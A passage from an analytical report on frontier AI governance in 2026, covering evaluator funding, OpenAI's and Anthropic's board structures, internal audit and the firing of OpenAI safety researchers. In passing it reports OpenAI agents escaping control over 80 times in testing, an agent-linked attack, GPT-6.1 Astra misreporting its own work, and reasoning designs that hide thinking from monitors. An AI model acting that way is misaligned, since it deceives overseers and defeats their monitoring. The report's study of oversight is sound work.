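Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent the cruder conflicts of interest, but a client that dislikes a report can still decline to commission another. However, fees let the field grow without a philanthropist funding every evaluator, and Koivula and Tlaie consider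 philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

Commercial evaluators are growing quickly. Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests for industry-specific tasks, has nearly quadrupled its staff this year, to about 30 people, and announced $40 million in new funding in August, according to CNBC. In September Anthropic said it would embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour, and it is paying Accenture directly.

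Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business partnership. This is uncomfortably close to Andersen's position. Accenture is so large that the evaluation fee can hardly matter to it, but the sales partnership might. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Anthropic did acknowledge that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

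### Paying and assigning reviewers differently

Most of the proposed remedies deal with one or two kinds of dependence and leave the others in place.

| Remedy | What it removes or weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, standard contracts and cooling-off periods | Hidden interests, bargaining over terms and quick moves between reviewer and developer | The developer's choice of reviewer, and its payments |
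| Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" | The reward for leniency, if lenient reviewers lose their accreditation | The developer's choice among accredited reviewers |
| A pooled fund that selects and pays reviewers | Direct payment, choice and renewal | Control over access, and the companies' influence on the fund |
| Public funding | Reliance on developers' money | Control over access, and reliance on government budgets |
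| Payment by insurers | Direct payment | Control over access, and the insurer's wish to keep the developer as a customer |
| Random assignment by a third party | Choice and renewal | Control over access, free computing and later job offers |

Brundage and colleagues propose the measures in the first two rows. Their "auditor of auditors" would resemble the body that Congress created after Enron. It could revoke a reviewer's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between reviewers and developers in either direction. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. These organizations would gain from more auditing, but the proposals would also restrict them.

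Gujarat's old system shows the risk of relying on accreditation. Its auditors needed certificates and could lose them for false reports, but the regulator's reviews of their audits were little more than a formality. Whoever audits the reviewers would therefore need to repeat some of their work, as the engineering colleges did, as well as check their qualifications. The same caution applies to California's new register of AI auditors and to the government licences that Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed for private verification organisations. If developers can choose among the licensed reviewers, they can still choose the most lenient.

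Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a way of paying for audits, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives. They think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. This argument is good for ordinary losses but much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer with a capped policy has no financial reason to care about damage above the cap.

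Koivula and Tlaie make a more specific proposal, in which each leading company would put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose the assessors, pay them and rotate them after a set period. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports when plants could pick the next auditor, but rotation makes more sense if a fund picks. The weak point is that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would provide the first money. As long as contributions are voluntary, companies that dislike the fund's choices can threaten to stop paying.

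Public money would avoid that threat, but the government would also have to choose reviewers carefully. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute picked Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale AI's main business was supplying AI training data, so the developers it tested could also be its customers.

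Random assignment has the strongest evidence behind it, but it is harder to arrange for AI than for factories. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all do the same job. AI evaluation has only a few dozen organisations in total, and a specialist in biological weapons cannot replace a specialist in deception. Reviewers also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where starting a new relationship is costly, so a third party could assign an evaluator to a developer for a fixed term of several years, with the developer having no say over renewal.

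The developer would still control an assigned evaluator's access. It could answer questions slowly or give very little notice before a release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outside evaluators already often get only 10 to 14 days. While reviews remain voluntary, a developer can also turn away an evaluator it did not choose.

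## What boards can stop, and what they have stopped

Even an evaluator that a developer could not choose or dismiss would need someone inside the company to act on its findings. The board of directors is usually the only body that can overrule a chief executive. Transluce's right to take disputes to OpenAI's SSC is therefore only as useful as the SSC's power to stop something.

A board needs five things to restrain management:

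1. a decision right over training, internal use or release
2. a legal duty that lets directors use that right when it costs investors money
3. information that management has not filtered
4. staff who can interpret the information
5. security against removal, so that directors can use their power more than once

OpenAI's original board used its greatest power once.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

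On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They said he was "not consistently candid" with them and thought this threatened the company's mission (Caputo, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, 2024). Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason (Fortune, 2026). Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats.

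OpenAI's board had a clear right to decide, and its duty was to the mission rather than to investors. It lacked reliable information, which was roughly its complaint about Altman. Its members were legally very secure because a nonprofit has no shareholders to vote them out. That protected them for less than a week, because the employees could leave and OpenAI was worth little without them.

This does not prove that investors always win. The directors gave little public explanation beyond the phrase about candour. If they had described a specific danger, they might have kept more staff on their side, though they might still have lost. A later board would probably have found fewer allies because, according to Caputo, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024.

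### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a company whose directors pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation controls it. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation by California's Attorney General. Bonta says the concessions he won ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

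Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions, and on paper they partly meet all five needs. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The SSC has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's board meetings. The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before changing its mission or weakening the Foundation's special shares.

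The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide on safety and security. They may not consider investors' returns. A director who argues against a safety delay because it would lose revenue breaks this rule, whereas a director of an ordinary company who delays a profitable product may have to justify the lost revenue to investors.

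The weak point is that OpenAI has not publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue, or published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right. Whether to release Astra is clearly a safety decision. But how many people should watch training runs at night could be a safety or a budget decision, and if it is a budget decision, the directors may weigh it against profit. Most of the mistakes before the Hugging Face attack were operational choices of this sort.

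The attorneys general also secured regular meetings, 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain major changes, and the right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense. When California Attorney General Bonta sued in November 2026, he named both the company and the Foundation, which was supposed to oversee it, as defendants. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to the two together as "OpenAI", so its accusations against OpenAI cover both.

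The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it does not directly test the restructuring terms. No court has ruled on its allegations. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. That objection may be fair, but it does not explain what the Foundation's directors knew.

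### Two delays and a part-time committee

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers comes from its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

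Kolter was testifying in court, so his account deserves more weight than a company's blog post. But in the quoted answers he does not name the models or say when the delays happened or how long they lasted. The committee predates the restructuring, so one or both delays could have happened before it. A two-day wait for a test to finish would also show much less about the committee's power than a two-month delay because the committee disputed a risk. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

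The SSC's members are part-time directors. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. It also had no chief executive. Asked in the same trial whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation needs people who can check the company's research, even if it does not need a research department, and Taylor's answer suggests that having them was not a priority.

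California's complaint shows why staff matter. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A handful of part-time directors cannot investigate that many incidents, so somebody has to decide which ones they hear about. If the company's managers decide, the committee sees only the incidents that managers already consider important. OpenAI's managers missed the significance of the message board in May, so they could not have warned the SSC about it.

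Directors have to put the mission first on both the Foundation's board and the company's, so the overlap between the boards should matter less for safety decisions than it first appears. But the same people approve the company's commercial plans and then have to judge a model those plans depend on. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

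### Paul Christiano's seat

The restructuring terms required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September that Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. An observer is not a director, so his appointment meets the requirement. The *OpenAI Report Card* reaches the same conclusion and notes that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. The appointment brought the number of Foundation-only directors to two out of 11.

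This also means that all the other members of the SSC sit on the company's board. The agreement allows this, but the committee would be more independent if most of its members were not on the board.

Christiano's expertise may matter more than his vote. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He can probably tell when something is missing from a safety argument, which is one of the hardest things for a part-time director to do. Kolter has technical expertise too, but without staff, two experts can review only a limited amount of material.

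Christiano kept his government post when he took the appointment, and he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is the right way to handle the conflict, but it means the government loses one of its best-qualified people for testing models.

In his statement on joining, Christiano worries that AI systems could soon automate AI research and make capabilities improve very quickly. Much of that would happen inside the company before any release, so a committee that can halt only releases would act too late. The SSC's approval right covers safety and security more broadly and may well extend to training and internal use, but both delays Kolter described concerned models awaiting the committee's review.

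OpenAI could clear up some of this in the annual public report on its progress towards the mission, which the restructuring terms require. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September, and none appears to have come out since. Not For Private Gain wants the report to describe when the SSC used its authority, what it learned about incidents and what resources it has. The terms do not seem to require that much detail, so OpenAI could publish a report on time and still leave the SSC's role unclear.

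### Who stopped training and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's pauses in August and September, and its decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, probably set the company back. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says the September pause did real harm to its competitive position. It made this claim in an essay credited to Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. OpenAI had an interest in making this claim, because it was arguing for limits that would also bind its rivals, but the claim is plausible, since models do not improve while training is paused.

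There is no public record of the SSC ordering or approving any of these stops. OpenAI announced the pauses as company decisions. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI researchers raised concerns and Altman defended the outcome, but it is unclear who made the final decision. Not For Private Gain found only one role that OpenAI had assigned to the SSC after the Hugging Face attack, which was to oversee the company's investigation. When Christiano joined in September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story.

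The SSC may have taken part privately. Management may also have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it expected the committee to refuse. A committee with a credible veto seldom has to use it, so a short list of vetoes doesn't prove that the committee is weak. But outsiders would see the same thing if the SSC had learned of the decision only after management made it.

Who approves a restart also matters, because management can end a pause that it began. Before OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, someone had to judge that the new controls were good enough, while rivals were presumably still training. An independent committee would be especially useful for that decision, but it is not known whether the SSC made it.

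The procedure that OpenAI published a month later does not give the SSC a clear role in such decisions. Any of three senior managers can veto a training run, while the SSC can see the safety case and might be able to intervene using its contractual approval right. To stop a run, a director would still have to notice the problem, argue that the contract covers it and persuade the committee. The head of safety could veto the run alone, but presumably has much less job security than a director because the chief executive can replace the head of safety.

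### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outside trustees power over who sits on its board but no direct power over its models. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who worked on the design, explains the arrangement. A special class of shares, Class T, lets the trustees elect four of the seven directors, a power that grew in stages. The trust also advises the board and the company's leaders.

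Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, citing his background in law and international affairs, but it is unclear whether he still serves or how many of the five seats are filled. The trust does not have to make public filings, as loops, a pseudonymous writer, notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so management cannot vote them out.

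The trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, but in early October 2026, according to loops, one of its seats was vacant, which left it without a majority. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so if the trust's three directors had wanted to stop a model and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

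Anthropic changed its share structure when it went public in November. Under the terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share that pays them nothing. They can therefore choose the directors whom the trust does not elect. The trust's directors hold a majority of the board's authorised seats, but if some of those seats fall vacant, they may no longer be a majority of the directors serving.

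The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can elect directors who are willing to dismiss him and remove its directors who are not. This is a serious power, but a slow and clumsy way to settle a dispute about one model. If trustees thought a release next week was too dangerous, they could advise against it or try to replace several directors in a few days.

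Other people can also overrule the trust. The original design included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly how this works. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the new structure as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on a few limited matters.

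If he is right, Anthropic's rules allow something close to what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the chief executive and staff together defeated the board, though a formal vote is more orderly than the OpenAI staff's threat to leave for Microsoft. A vote could also protect safety if employees were more worried about it than the founders, but then employees would agree with the trust and have no reason to overrule it.

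Anthropic's directors also have a weaker duty than OpenAI's. They must balance investors' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors this balancing could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The law therefore allows directors to vote either to delay a risky model or to release it, provided they weigh these interests.

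Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors it has chosen largely support his view, although he may undervalue Narasimhan's experience. Anthropic says Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Unlike most technology executives, he has had regulators judge the evidence for his products. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, and it is unclear what staff the committee has.

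The trust's only publicly known actions are appointments, such as Narasimhan's. There is no public record of it removing a director, or of its directors stopping a model. Anthropic's management may have been careful enough that nobody had to intervene. Without such a case, nobody knows how the trust would behave in a serious conflict with the founders.

| What a board needs | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's trust and board |
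|---|---|---|
| Decision right | Can halt releases; reach over training is unclear | Trust elects a majority of directors but has no direct say over models |
| Duty | Mission only, on safety and security | Balance of investors, affected people and the public purpose |
| Information | Chair and Christiano observe the company's board; whether the SSC hears of incidents is unclear | Little is public |
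| Staff | None visible in September 2026 | Little is public |
| Security | No shareholders above the Foundation; nine of 11 directors sit on both boards | Trustees choose successors; founders and employees may be able to overrule them |

### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have no comparable outside body above the board. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, as Lévesque notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with extra votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting rights, which The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares with the Anthropic founders' shares. Musk controls xAI.

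The boards of these companies can formally overrule management, but a controlling founder can replace directors who do so. These boards therefore fail the test of security, whatever information or staff they have. Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal governance body to approve its safety cases, which is better than leaving the decision to the team that built the model. But that body is part of the company and has no independent source of power. There is little public evidence that Meta or xAI has a committee that could halt a release against the owner's wishes.

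Founder control could sometimes help safety. Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year even if most of Meta's investors objected, while a chief executive without special shares might lose their job for it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic's founders in the same tradition. In all these cases, founder control protects the founder from investors, whatever the founder wants to do. If the founder is in a hurry, an outside reviewer has nobody inside the company to appeal to.

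### Whether profit wins anyway

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's can restrain the profit motive. According to Caputo, Tallarita argues that a team or committee inside a company will not last unless the company's structure includes a power that can counterbalance the chief executive. Caputo thinks the events of 2023 confirmed this. Lévesque goes further, arguing that AI companies need so much capital that, whatever their legal form, they resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of money.

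The word "any" is too strong. Kolter's two delays are evidence that the SSC is more than decorative, and OpenAI gave up at least some commercial advantage when it paused training and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. But the case against Tallarita is much weaker, because he could accept that boards win small disputes and still expect them to lose large ones. OpenAI's management also chose the pauses itself, so they don't show that a board could have forced them.

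It is also unclear that caution conflicted with profit, so a purely commercial company might have made the same choices. By September OpenAI was under state investigation, had a damaged reputation and was reportedly within about a year of a stock market listing. Another breach could have cost it far more than a pause. GPT-6.1 Astra was also more deceptive about its own work than its predecessor, which made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one.

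A better test would be a case where management wanted to release a model, the board refused for long enough to cost the company a lot of money, and the directors kept their seats. There is no public example at any of these companies. Kolter's delays may include one, and OpenAI could show whether they do by publishing the date, reason and length of each delay.

Making directors harder to remove is the obvious remedy, but it has risks. Fried, a critic of such arrangements, told Fortune that members of Ben & Jerry's independent board "could do whatever they wanted", however much they damaged its parent company, Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion in pension money from Unilever. Fried's warning applies less well to AI, where a reckless release could harm people who own no shares. Still, directors whom nobody can remove may misjudge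 a risk or stop paying attention.

Caputo would also protect people further down the company. He compares a safety team to the US Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and do not lose their jobs when the president disagrees with their interest rate decisions. He proposes that OpenAI's board ratify the members of the Safety Advisory Group, that the company protect them and its testing team from dismissal, and that a separate fund pay for their work. He accepts that this would slow decisions and cost money, and he thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

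Caputo's argument is mainly about information. When he wrote in 2024, the chief executive appointed the advisory group, and the board relied on that group to learn about dangerous capabilities. If the group decided a risk was not a real problem, it could recommend doing nothing. The board's veto would then be useless, however secure its members were, because nobody would have told them there was anything to stop.

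## Internal audit and staff who raise concerns

A warning usually starts with an employee who notices something odd. That person has to recognise that it matters and tell a manager, who has to pass it on, and somebody has to explain it to the board while there is still time to act. A warning can fail to reach the board at any of these steps, even if nobody hides it. OpenAI's on-call team, for example, traced the June alert to its agents and decided that the evaluation could continue.

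If a warning has to pass through four people, and each recognises it and passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the board only about 41% of the time. Adding a second route that is equally reliable and fails independently raises that to about 65%. Internal auditors, whistleblowing channels and outside evaluators can each provide such a route. But they all depend on employees who are willing to talk, so fear among staff could block every route at once.

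### How internal audit works

An internal audit unit checks whether a company's governance and controls work, and reports directly to the board. The practice dates to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an AI developer could adopt it.

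A safety team builds and runs safeguards and usually answers to management, while the internal audit unit checks safeguards that other people built. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a cooling-off period before anyone from a safety team audits work they recently helped design.

Internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need, whereas an external reviewer gets only the access it can negotiate. Internal auditors also stay long enough to see whether managers fix the problems they find. However, they are less independent than an external reviewer, which weakens their credibility because outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself.

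The work has five stages:

1. The auditors learn the company's aims, its strategy and how much risk it is willing to accept.
2. They list the main risks and rank them by likelihood and impact, using incident records and near misses.
3. They trace how each risk could lead to harm and identify the controls along the way. If the risk is that someone uses a model for a cyberattack, the controls include capability tests, filters on the model's output, monitoring, incident response and the decision to release.
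4. The head of the unit, called the chief audit executive, chooses which controls to examine over the next year, and the board approves the plan.
5. The auditors test whether each control is well designed and whether it works in practice. They report to management and the board, and each problem gets an owner and usually a deadline.

Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary plan that sets aside 80 days to examine incident response because the company has never tested it. In their sample finding, the company deleted conversation logs under its normal retention rules before investigators could use them. Such problems are mundane compared with whether a model can build a weapon, but the failures at OpenAI in May and June were of this kind.

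### What to audit, how often and with whom

Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them or the company's governance. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists and their findings go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper because they rely mainly on interviews and documents.

A governance audit alone can be badly misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit agency that hackers broke into in 2017. It had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents but had not patched known vulnerabilities. Gomez and colleagues rate audits that cover all three areas as the most durable and the most expensive.

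Auditors normally review high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for an industry that releases a major model roughly every 110 days, by one estimate the paper cites. They can respond to a sudden problem with a rapid review, but even that takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had ordered a rapid review when a team saw the message board in late May, the auditors would have finished in July, around the time of the attack.

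Internal audit is a poor way to raise an alarm, but a good way to check whether alarms work. In the spring, auditors could have traced a few old alerts from the monitoring tool to the on-call team and beyond, and asked who had the authority to stop a run. Automated checks can run continuously and would be faster, but someone would then have to audit the software that runs them.

A company also has to decide whether to run internal audit in-house or hire an outside firm. An outside firm is quicker to set up and looks more independent than an in-house team, but it knows the company less well, needs to take sensitive data outside the company, and may have consulting services to sell. Companies can switch later. The British bank Monzo moved from fully outsourced audit in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024.

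Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The executive could read the most sensitive material and give the specialists only what they need. This seems right, partly because the specialists would work for a unit that answers to the board, though Gomez and colleagues do not stress this reason. At present, outside specialists usually negotiate with the managers whose work they are reviewing.

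Internal auditors who report to the board are only as independent as the board. At Meta, they would report to directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can replace. Jonas Schuett, whose 2024 paper was among the first to propose internal audit for AI developers, also saw founder-led companies as a difficulty.

There is no public evidence that any AI developer has an internal audit unit covering catastrophic risks from its models. Gomez and colleagues name none, and they found little evidence that outside checks covered the developers' governance either. Alphabet, Meta and newly listed Anthropic presumably have internal auditors for their accounts and ordinary controls, and those auditors may review AI safety without saying so. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, compared nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) and still recommended that Google DeepMind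 establish an independent audit and that Meta create a way to audit its safety framework.

### Why outside reviewers need employees

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Outsiders can ask for a document only if they have some idea that it exists, but an employee can tell them that the real discussion took place in another chat channel, or that a different tool raised the important alert.

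OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo is a problem for this reason, even if managers choose the names honestly. They would pick the people who know most about the safeguards under review, and would probably not think of an engineer who works nights and has started ignoring a certain alert. Apollo would then hear from the system's designers how it should work, and might never meet the engineer who knows it doesn't work that way. Apollo can suggest other names, but only if it already knows about those people.

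Investigators with legal powers still need help from insiders. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, according to The Vanguard. If an employee told investigators which records to name, they could make a narrower demand that a company would find harder to answer with public material.

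Employees also argue internally for outside evaluators. Before the Hugging Face investigation, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. His colleague Mikita Balesni later watched evaluators bargain with the company over small improvements in access. Mowshowitz quotes what Balesni asked colleagues in his last week at OpenAI: "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Altman had already promised employee-like access.

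### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable. Over the summer, people at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drew up a proposal asking companies not to build them. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal in August. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it,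 and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. The two exchanged messages on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into meetings at the same hour and fired them.

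OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says an investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers had described in public. The company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

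Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

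Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she later opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes each of them mishandled or who received it. No one has publicly established where The Information got its story. The researchers say they never received a written explanation.

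Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on sensitive information while doing the outside work their job requires, especially if the rules for that work are vague. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", but OpenAI's concern about them is fair because it cannot check afterwards what its employees said. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the details of a dismissal, but it does not explain why OpenAI would not give each researcher the reasons in writing.

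### After the dismissals

The dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns, even if they were justified. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang fears employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is happening.

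These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, so they deserve some caution. But the mechanism is plausible. Employees who cannot tell what their colleagues did wrong also cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so the easiest course is to avoid them all. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, which would require very little of OpenAI.

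On 8 October, the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board members, the SSC and two advisory groups, asking the company to keep its models monitorable and to protect open discussion of safety. The SSC's response is not publicly known. At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). None of the three researchers appears to have filed a lawsuit or formal complaint.

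Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has mostly not happened. METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI named in November, though its contract was narrower than METR had proposed.

### What changed after 2024

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were alleged to have leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

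At that time, employees who left OpenAI could also lose out financially by criticising it. The company was in a public dispute over non-disparagement terms, in which departing employees promise not to criticise it, and over clauses that let it take back their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigation that followed Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023.

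In June 2024 the dispute culminated in "Right to Warn", an open letter calling for stronger whistleblower rights. The following month, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that it has no such clauses, except where an employee and the company have agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict public statements, but not reports inside the company or to regulators.

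Former OpenAI staff are now better able to criticise the company. Balesni, Korbak and Wang did so publicly about a week after OpenAI dismissed them, whereas Kokotajlo had to give up equity for that freedom. Meta has been less tolerant of criticism. An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy there, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

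The 2024 reforms mostly helped former employees of AI developers, but an outside reviewer needs to hear from current employees who want to keep their jobs.

### Whistleblowing policies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute sent the companies in its index a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned it, but Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, saying nothing had changed since the previous year. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its results do not reflect the dismissals.

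OpenAI publishes its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and keeps a broader whistleblowing policy internal. Meta also keeps its policy internal but summarises it in a public code of conduct. The Institute found no public policy at xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral, although some mention whistleblowing rules elsewhere.

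Anthropic and Meta say they protect current and former employees, contractors, research collaborators, suppliers with access to company systems, and people who help a whistleblower. OpenAI's answer lists all of these except former employees. The omission could matter if the company retaliated against someone after dismissing them, but not for the dismissal itself, which happens to a current employee. Former employees may still have some legal protection.

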